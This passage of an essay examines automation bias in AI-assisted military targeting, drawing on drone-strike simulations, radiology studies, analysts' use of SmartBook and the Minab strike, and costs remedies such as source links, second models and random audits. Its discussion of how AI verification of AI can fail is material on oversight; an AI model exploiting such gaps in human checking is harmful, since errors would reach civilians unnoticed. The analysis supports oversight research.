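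The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable, so improving the cues helps people find the marked targets but also makes them more likely to overlook everything else. People relied even more on reliable cues when the terrain looked more realistic.

The detection model might draw boxes around the vans and the dish in the compound but not around the woman and the children. An operator who opened the video would have all of them on her screen. If the boxes had been right all week, she would probably look at the vans and the dish first, and the family is visible for only four seconds.

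### A robot that disagreed at random

The spacecraft students could reopen any reading as often as they liked, but participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) couldn't return to the evidence after seeing it. The researchers presented the task as a simulation of drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

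After the participant answered, a robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed half of the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory experiment, 135 people | Online experiment, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
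| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer, and people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement carried no information. When the robot disagreed, people who kept their answers had initially been more confident (about 66 points) than those who changed them (about 50).

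Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. But changing an answer could be sensible for someone who thought the robot was good at the task, and participants in the online experiment rated its ability well above their own. Suppose a participant is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 85 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the robot to be right in 69 percent of their disagreements, so she should switch. The frequent disagreements would also be weak evidence that the robot was unreliable, because a robot as good as she believed would still disagree with her six or more times in 12 rounds about a fifth of the time.

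On this reading, the participants reasoned fairly well from a false belief about the machine, and nothing in the experiment could correct that belief. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and they couldn't look at the marked image again. An operator with the recording could at least look again.

Participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". The researchers take this as a sign that people took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation.

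### Radiologists who receive a suggestion with the scan

Radiologists are probably the closest civilian parallel to an operator who has the model's description and the video. They have years of training, the scan is open in front of them, and a mistake can be fatal.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of how far clinicians defer to a machine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten supplied ratings were correct, to build the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

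| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column, which is not from the study, shows what each group would score over the 40 mammograms if its two rates applied to the 28 right suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the scans would have scored 70 percent. The most experienced radiologists did about as well, and the other two groups did worse. All three groups gained by rejecting some of the wrong suggestions, but they lost about as much or more by rejecting some of the right ones.

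All the radiologists could see the scans, yet even the very experienced ones misread most of those that came with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists' error rates don't predict what happens in a clinic, because the AI product was imaginary and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

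People may respond to bad advice from other people much as they do to bad advice from models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate regardless of the label. So an army would not remove the problem by having an analyst, rather than a model, write "command post".

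The same paper cites older research on computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Incorrect marks made some readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without help. In one population-scale study, diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.919 to 0.871, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

Marks of this kind change where radiologists look. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, found measurable differences in how long readers spent on the image, how soon they looked at a lesion and how much of the lungs their gaze covered. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays included in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI. The drop came from images in which the software had found nothing, where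 reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while reading time for images with findings hardly changed.

When the software finds nothing on a scan, its only possible error is to have missed something. Radiologists looked about 18 percent less at these scans, even though a second look could reveal an omission. Looking less may be a good use of their time if the software misses very little. For an operator, the equivalent would be to skim the video whenever the description reads "no civilians observed".

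### Radiologists who edit a drafted report

Newer systems draft the radiologist's full report, which is closer to a model-generated description than a mark or a rating is. Most results from the clinic are favourable. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently reported on each patient's images, one starting from a model's draft. The reports based on drafts averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others, and agreed slightly better with expert review. A senior radiologist revised both sets before anyone used them.

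Model-written drafts also save time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which preliminary reports cut reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Readers also detected several abnormalities more often. For example, they found 90.8 percent of cases of a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs, up from 84.3 percent. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, which covers 23,960 X-ray studies at one institution, links drafts to more efficient documentation. The model in that study usually finished a draft in three seconds.

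These benefits are consistent with the mammography results. A draft that is usually right can raise the average quality of reports even though radiologists tend to follow it when it is wrong. An operator needs to know what happens when the model is wrong, which is hard to tell from an average.

Model-written drafts are now nearly as good as the reports radiologists write alone. In one large study covered by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers accepted 70.5 percent of the reports a model wrote alone and 73.3 percent of radiologists' reports. They judged that the model missed a finding in 18.5 percent of cases and the radiologists in 17.8 percent.

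In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI model alone outperformed the radiologists who had its help, so their changes made its results worse on balance. The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they couldn't zoom in or see patients' earlier scans, and they were using an academic model that no regulator had certified. The researchers also suggest that the timing and presentation of the AI's output may affect how well people use it. Still, the result supports the view that operators should defer to a good model.

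Human review has had more encouraging results with written notes of medical consultations. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts such notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. They had particular difficulty with omissions. A doctor who edits a note of her own consultation can compare the draft with her memory of it, whereas the operator remembers only what she has seen of the compound on a screen.

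It is unclear whether well-written text makes people defer more than a bare rating does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but identifies no study that tested it directly.

### Analysts who stopped checking the sources

Gangi Reddy and colleagues interviewed ten intelligence analysts with government and military experience while the analysts explored reports from SmartBook, software that drafts situation reports from news articles. The analysts were sceptical at first and used the source links a lot, checking whether the sources were authentic and whether the text represented them correctly. They checked less as they got to know the system and judged it reliable.

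Some of that decline is reasonable. People don't check every statement by a colleague who has been right for years, and the analysts described their trust in the software similarly. Three of the ten saw no need for further research before trusting the reports, while three did. Two said their trust depended on how much harm wrong information could do. The evidence comes from interviews and a questionnaire, so it shows the direction of the change but not what share of the links analysts opened.

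SmartBook's links deserved closer attention. The researchers used another model to test whether the cited source fully supported each sentence, and only 69.2 percent passed. The claims in the other sentences may still have been true, and the testing model may have made mistakes. But a reader who sees a link after nearly every sentence, as SmartBook's readers did, could easily assume that the sources support what the sentences say.

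Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also tried the software and mostly read the summaries. They thought knowing where information came from was important, but less important than getting it quickly and in the right format. They are closer to the operator's position than the analysts are, but two people are far too few to show how commanders in general would behave.

### What carries over to an operator

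Most participants in the spacecraft and drone experiments were students or people recruited online. Trained officers would probably do better, up to a point. In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the earlier research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. This fits the results for students who had experienced an early failure, who made fewer mistakes but still made some.

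Checking was also much easier in the laboratory than it would be in a headquarters. Even on the spacecraft, students checked less when it took more effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1 percent when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. They took 21 to 28 seconds on average to check a diagnosis and order a repair. An operator with fourteen seconds for each strike has less time, and may have forty minutes of video to examine. The video may also be ambiguous, whereas the spacecraft's readings clearly showed that the aid was wrong. The 93.5 percent checking rate is therefore almost certainly too high an estimate for that operator.

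People under time pressure usually have other work to do as well. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when several tasks compete for their attention. The students in the spacecraft experiment had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a signal while dealing with faults. An operator may be following several strikes, a radio net and her own troops' positions at once.

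Higher stakes might instead make operators check the data more closely. No student expected a wrong repair order to kill anyone, and Holbrook and colleagues could only ask people to imagine dead children. Someone who knows that a real family may be in the yard has a much stronger reason to look closely. But operators in a real conflict may also fear for their own troops, and no experiment reproduced that fear. The people who watched Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul knew that lives depended on their judgment, and they misread what they saw partly because they feared another bombing.

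The experiments may be most misleading about feedback. A student who followed a wrong diagnosis found out about a minute later, because the alarm stayed red after the repair. That experience was the best protection against the next mistake. An operator who approves a strike on a clinic may never learn that it was a clinic, particularly if nobody on her side visits the site. She could work with a model for a year, see no evidence of a mistake, and conclude that it makes none. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments take a few hours to produce effects that normally develop over months or years.

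Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't always apply to another, and the same may be true of evidence. The experiment with cues is a good guide to boxes drawn on drone video. The spacecraft and mammography experiments correspond to a label such as "command post", which an operator can compare with the picture. None of these experiments tests a claim of absence such as "no civilians observed".

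None of these experiments gave serving officers a language model's report, the underlying data and a planted error to find. The pilots of the unmanned aircraft were military, but they had cues instead of text. SmartBook's analysts had text and sources, but the researchers planted no errors and didn't measure how many errors the analysts caught.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a military setting. In the study, 62 US military cadets spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser, whose work included validating targets. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human moved in that direction. The adviser then recommended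 protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. The cadets were making a moral judgment and had no data to check, but these second changes suggest that their earlier answers depended a good deal on having heard only one side.

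## Ways of giving operators the evidence, and what each costs

The students in the spacecraft experiments could check a diagnosis with a few clicks. An operator who wants to check "no civilians observed" may need forty minutes, which she then can't spend on another site. Whether the check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the description is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, B the harm avoided if it does, and c the cost of the check. The check pays only if

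q · d · B > c

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a fuller version of this rule, in which more effort raises d by smaller and smaller amounts and whoever finds an error also has to redo the work.

In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, civilians are present at 3.2 percent of the sites whose descriptions don't mention them. If watching the whole video reveals them nine times in ten, an analyst checking these sites will find civilians at one site for every 35 videos, or 23 hours of watching. Few people would consider that too much work to prevent a strike on a family. But if a better model cuts the 3.2 percent to 0.32, finding one such site takes 231 hours, or nearly six working weeks, and almost every video the analyst watches will confirm the description.

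### Why careful people stop checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint about office work, calculates how long a person should check a model's draft. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time it takes to repair one, and L the time lost later if nobody finds it. The chance of having missed an error falls exponentially as the person keeps looking. She should stop once the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found is down to

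κ / (L − R)

If the chance is below the stopping point before she starts, she shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes, so the stopping point is 0.85 percent.

| Chance that the draft has an error | Best checking time | Chance that an error gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

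When the model becomes ten times as accurate, the checker saves more than eleven minutes, but just as many errors get through. The work becomes more accurate only once the model is good enough to need no checking.

A wrong description can kill a family, while an office error might waste ten hours of work. Even if an army counted a death as equal to only one year of an analyst's working time, the stopping point would fall to about 0.004 percent, and nearly every description would deserve a check. But the operator doesn't bear that loss herself, and she may never hear of it. Huang and colleagues show that workers who correctly weigh their own effort and losses can check less than their institution would want, even when nobody is biased or mistaken about the odds. A better AI model can make some of them check even less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in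 software review: when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote, a shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful.

Rare errors are also harder to see. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. In the rule, q fell by a factor of 50 and d also fell, so the expected yield of a check fell by a factor of 66. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

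Higher stakes may help less than one would hope. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a target's frequency affected people's searches more than the reward for finding it, though larger rewards for rare targets did help.

### The time available

The table shows how long reviewers could have spent on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran, and how long they would have at Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 a day.

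| Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer, no breaks | Twenty reviewers, no breaks | Twenty reviewers, eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | Under 6 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell has roughly twenty people, who also have other work to do. None of these times is long enough to watch forty minutes of video at normal speed.

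Defense One (2026) took the Minab strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough. But Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Screening does save time, but whether analysts use that time for verification depends on how many more targets their commanders ask for.

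The shortage also comes partly from staffing choices. Watching forty minutes of video for each of 1,000 targets takes 667 hours, which 84 people could do in one eight-hour shift each. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, 29 people would be enough. The cell that did this kind of work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people. Finding people with the right training would be harder. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely fill such posts.

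An army that won't hire those people has to make each check cheaper or choose its checks better. The main proposals repair different faults.

| Remedy | Mainly helps with | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to the data | Invention, misclassification | Omission |
| Data before the text | Framing, misclassification | Details the operator can't spot herself |
| A second describer or sensor | Omission, misclassification | Errors that both share |
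| Statements of gaps and image age | Omission, especially of uncertainty | Framing |
| Highlights on the image | Misclassification | Omission |
| Random audits | Unknown error rates | The target at hand |
| Automated re-review | Misclassification based on old records | A family that arrived this morning |

### Links from the text to the data

A source link connects a claim to the frame, track or record that supports it, which makes the claim easier to check. If a description includes two guards at the gate and links to minute 31 of the recording, the operator can see within seconds whether they exist, whereas a link to the whole recording saves her very little time.

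There is good evidence that people check more when checking is easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference to how often people accepted its wrong answers on easy mazes, but people accepted fewer on hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more. In Lijo's model, too, fewer errors get through when checks are easier, whereas a more accurate AI mostly saves time.

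Links can also mislead. In situation reports generated by SmartBook, 97 percent of sentences had a citation. But when Gangi Reddy and colleagues tested the citations with another model, about a third were irrelevant to the sentence they accompanied (precision was 64.7 percent). Analysts also followed the links less as they got used to the system.

A claim that no one is present has no frame to link to, but the software could show the operator the ten frames in which its detection model came closest to reporting a person. If the model mistook a woman in the yard for a shadow, she would probably be in one of them. Checking them takes about a minute and would let operators catch some omissions. This would fail if the model had processed none of the frames showing her.

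### Showing the data before the text

An operator who watches the video before she reads the model's description, "command post", has to interpret the vans and the dish herself. This protects her from the description's framing, and if she writes down what she saw, she can't later adjust it to fit the text.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but required more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of similar measures, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation, in which people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so users who can switch such a measure off probably will.

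The operator can't watch forty minutes of video for every site, even with twenty colleagues. She could look at one still for every thirty seconds, 80 in all, but a family that crosses the yard in four seconds would have only a 13 percent chance of appearing in any of them. If the software selects clips instead, its selection determines what she sees first. A reasonable compromise is to show the whole video first only for buildings where people might live. Even then, she may know from other sources what she is supposed to find, as did the people who watched Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul, who had the video but also a warning about a white Corolla.

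### A second describer

A second model might detect the family that the first one missed. How much it helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. In the 1,000-site example, the first model misses the civilians at 30 of the 100 sites that have them. Suppose the second model also misses them at 30. If its errors are independent of the first model's, both will miss the civilians at 9 sites, and civilians will be present at 1.0 percent of the sites where neither model reports any. If both miss the civilians at 24 sites, that share is 2.6 percent, not much better than the 3.2 percent with one model.

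Two models with similar training data may well share errors, especially if they process the same frames. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that using AI to verify AI can then produce false confidence, because the measured amount of checking looks adequate while more errors get through. Agreement between the models is weak evidence unless the army has run both on videos with known contents to estimate how often they make the same errors.

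A different kind of evidence is more likely to be independent. A thermal camera may pick up people who blend into the ground in ordinary video, though perhaps not people under an awning. At Minab, the school's website would have been an independent source. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by relying on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. Such sources take more work to use than a second model, because someone has to send the aircraft or search the records.

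Adding a second person may not improve detection either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together for rare targets, detection did not increase. The pair might do better if each searched alone without knowing the other's answer.

A second description can also expose framing. If the operator sees "six military-age males gathering" next to "six men eating in a courtyard", she can tell that the suspicion comes from the wording. An army could instruct one model to make the strongest case it can that each site is civilian. But if that model objects to all 1,000 sites, operators will soon learn to ignore it.

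### Stating what nobody saw

The software could replace "No civilians observed" with a longer line: "No people detected, 10:00–10:40. Eastern third of yard hidden. One frame in ten seconds processed. Latest ground-level report: none." An operator who reads this knows roughly how thorough the search was. The software should take the details of the hidden area and the frame rate from the camera's log, because a language model might leave them out.

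If the description relies on a satellite photograph, it should give the date the photograph was taken. At Minab the pictures were reportedly seven years old, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old pictures with current ones, according to Albergotti. So a date may be useful mainly because it prompts reviewers to make that comparison. The software could block approval until someone has opened a recent picture. At the earlier estimate of ten minutes per comparison, twenty people working without breaks could make the comparison for 1,000 targets a day but not for 5,000.

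Minab is also the best evidence of how this remedy fails, since commanders in a hurry reportedly bypassed the platform's warnings about old intelligence. Almost every drone video has some hidden ground, so a warning about it would appear on almost every video and be easy to bypass. Operators are more likely to read a specific statement such as "eastern third hidden" than "view partly obstructed", but after a few hundred descriptions they may stop noticing that too.

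### Highlights on the image

Some software can highlight the parts of an image that led to a label. If it highlights only the satellite dish in an image labeled "command post", the operator learns that the label depends on the dish. This is useful if she knows that clinics have dishes too.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes an experiment in which people looked for faults with help from an AI system. The system improved their performance when it was right, but harmed it or made no difference when it was wrong. The researchers found little sign of overreliance and suggest this may be because their system was not very reliable. An operator whose software is usually right might be less sceptical.

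People agreed faster with the AI system's correct findings of no fault when it had a highlighting function, even though it highlighted nothing on those images. The researchers doubt that this was overreliance, since they found little evidence of it elsewhere. Still, an operator who reads "no civilians observed" might similarly assume that the software has searched and cleared a yard with no highlights.

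### Random audits

An audit can find omissions that no operator would think to look for. The auditor picks silent descriptions at random and watches the whole video behind each one. If 3.2 percent of silent descriptions hide civilians, the chance that n checks find at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ

An audit of 20 videos has about a 48 percent chance of revealing the problem, and an audit of 100 has about a 96 percent chance. At forty minutes per video, the larger audit takes about 67 hours.

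Showing that a model is good takes more work. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of descriptions that mention no civilians have left out civilians who were present, an army needs 299 checks in a row that find no such omission. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, that would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The checks take 199 hours of viewing. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take 2,995 checks with no omissions, or about a year of one analyst's working time.

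A model with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would still have a 78 percent chance of failing this test, because all 299 checks must come back clean. A model over the limit can also pass if the auditor makes mistakes. If she notices only 70 percent of the hidden civilians, 299 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 1.4 percent, and she would need 427 clean checks to show that it is below 1 percent.

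An audit's result applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Operators can't use an audit of clear days to judge descriptions made in haze, or an audit of Claude to judge the models that replaced it. They also can't learn from the audit whether a particular compound has a family in the yard, although an auditor who works before the strikes could stop the ones she happens to check.

Operators need to know the results, because people who believe a model is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in drafts against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of drafts. When given the true rate, it let none through. The reviewer was a machine with explicit instructions about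 costs, so the size of the effect may be very different in people. Lijo's model also implies that trusting a system ten times too much leads to nearly five times the loss of trusting it ten times too little, if errors are common enough to be worth checking for.

The army could also plant test cases in the operator's queue, such as a video in which a family is known to cross the yard. This would give her feedback that real strikes rarely provide. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that readers did not catch more cancers with planted cases than when two people read each scan. The army would also have to make sure that nobody mistakes a test for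 a real case. In 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a Soviet attack because simulated data had got into the live computers.

### Automated re-review after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some targeting experts had proposed an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder.

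Having software flag doubtful labels for people to check may be the quickest way to find a mistake like the one at Minab. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 targets have the wrong label, and the software flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 correct ones. Checking the 108 flagged targets at ten minutes each takes 18 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, and leaves one wrong label among the 892 unflagged targets. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published how often the new function catches errors.

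In the example, 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, so the reviewers are again looking for something rare. They may also start to treat anything unflagged as cleared. Some staff were reportedly relying on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence even before these changes, and the new function gives them more reason to wait for a warning.

The new function also can't correct the authoritative databases. If an analyst confirms that a building is a school but nobody updates its record, the next person to use the record will see the old label and have to rely on the building being flagged again. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated or incorrect intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

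### Weak connections and untrained eyes

Some operators can't receive the video. The description "Command post, no civilians observed" is 35 characters long and will get through on almost any radio. Forty minutes of video at 3 megabits per second is about 900 megabytes, which would take eight hours to arrive at 250 kilobits per second. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of civilian users, notes that unreliable connections and expensive mobile data make it slower and harder to verify a model's answers. A military unit may have the same trouble if an enemy jams its radio.

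Ten compressed stills of 200 kilobytes each would arrive over the same connection in about a minute. They would be enough to check a claim about guards at the gate, or to show the operator the frames most likely to contain a person. Alternatively, an analyst with a good connection could watch the whole video and be given the power to stop the strike. At Uruzgan, the screeners in Florida had the video but could not stop the strike, and they had to relay their doubts through the drone crew.

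Other operators have the video but can't interpret it. Their d in the rule is low, so a check may not be worth the time and effort even when the data are a click away. In the mammography study, the least experienced radiologists were right only about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Huang and colleagues find that a small difference in the ability to detect errors can lead one worker to verify the AI's output and a slightly weaker one to accept it unchecked. As the model improves, operators need more skill to make a check worthwhile. If errors become ten times rarer, a check has to be ten times as effective, or take a tenth of the time and effort, to be as worthwhile as before.

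Training raises d, but a commander with many other duties is unlikely to become a good imagery analyst. She may do better to ask an analyst a specific question, such as whether anything in the yard rules out a clinic. She would still depend on a description, but it would come from someone who has seen the video and whom she can question.

### When verification uses up the time saved

Nuclear early warning is the hardest case for all these remedies because, as Amoroso and colleagues argue, checking an alarm can use up the minutes gained by raising it sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that software raises the alarm five minutes earlier than the old system. If officers then need six minutes to confirm it, as they did at NORAD in 1979, and the old system's warnings needed no such check, leaders have one minute less than before.

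Operators can't safely skip checking the evidence, even if the software is very accurate. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in 100,000, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Some confirmation also can't be hurried. An earlier alarm would only have made Petrov wait longer for the ground radars.

An earlier alarm is still useful if officers can use the wait to contact the sensor sites and prepare. But anyone arguing for it has to count the minutes left after verification, not the minutes gained at detection.

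The nuclear argument is much weaker for the compound. No missile is on its way, and a command post in a building will usually still be there in an hour. If AI saves eight hours of staff work on a target, the staff can spend forty minutes watching the video and still keep more than 90 percent of the time saved. The argument applies to conventional strikes only when the target is about to move or fire, or when commanders have already committed the saved time to working on more targets.

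### The case against more raw data

One objection to sending operators more data at all is that a person already following several feeds, a radio and a map may decide worse with another video. Gangi Reddy and colleagues note that readers of situation reports often struggle with information that is too dense, which is why people write the reports. On the Vincennes, the airliner's true altitude was among the readouts, but nobody with the power to stop the missile put the numbers together in time.

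People can also make good output worse by correcting it. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* cites research in which people who stepped in to improve an automated system often reduced its performance. The researchers add that extensive cross-checking doesn't always help and that the right amount depends on the work.

Video can make an operator's decisions much worse or much better, depending on whether she uses it to replace the model's judgment or only to veto it. In the earlier example, the model classifies 95 percent of the 1,000 sites correctly, the operator classifies 80 percent correctly, and half of the sites are command posts. If she strikes every site that the model labels a command post, she hits 25 that are not. If she relies on her own reading of the videos instead, she hits 100. If she strikes only the sites that both she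 and the model label command posts, and their errors are independent, she hits 5.

A veto also means giving up 95 real command posts, which may be too great a loss if they are directing fire at her own troops. Nor does the veto protect civilians when the model correctly reports them and she overrules it because she can't see them. An army could guard against this by requiring a second person to agree before an operator sets aside a report of civilians.

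Overload is therefore a strong objection to sending every operator every feed or asking a commander under fire to watch forty minutes of video, but a weak one to letting her open ten frames or having an analyst watch the recording before a planned strike. Text can also overload operators. At 5,000 targets a day, a new description would arrive every 17 seconds.
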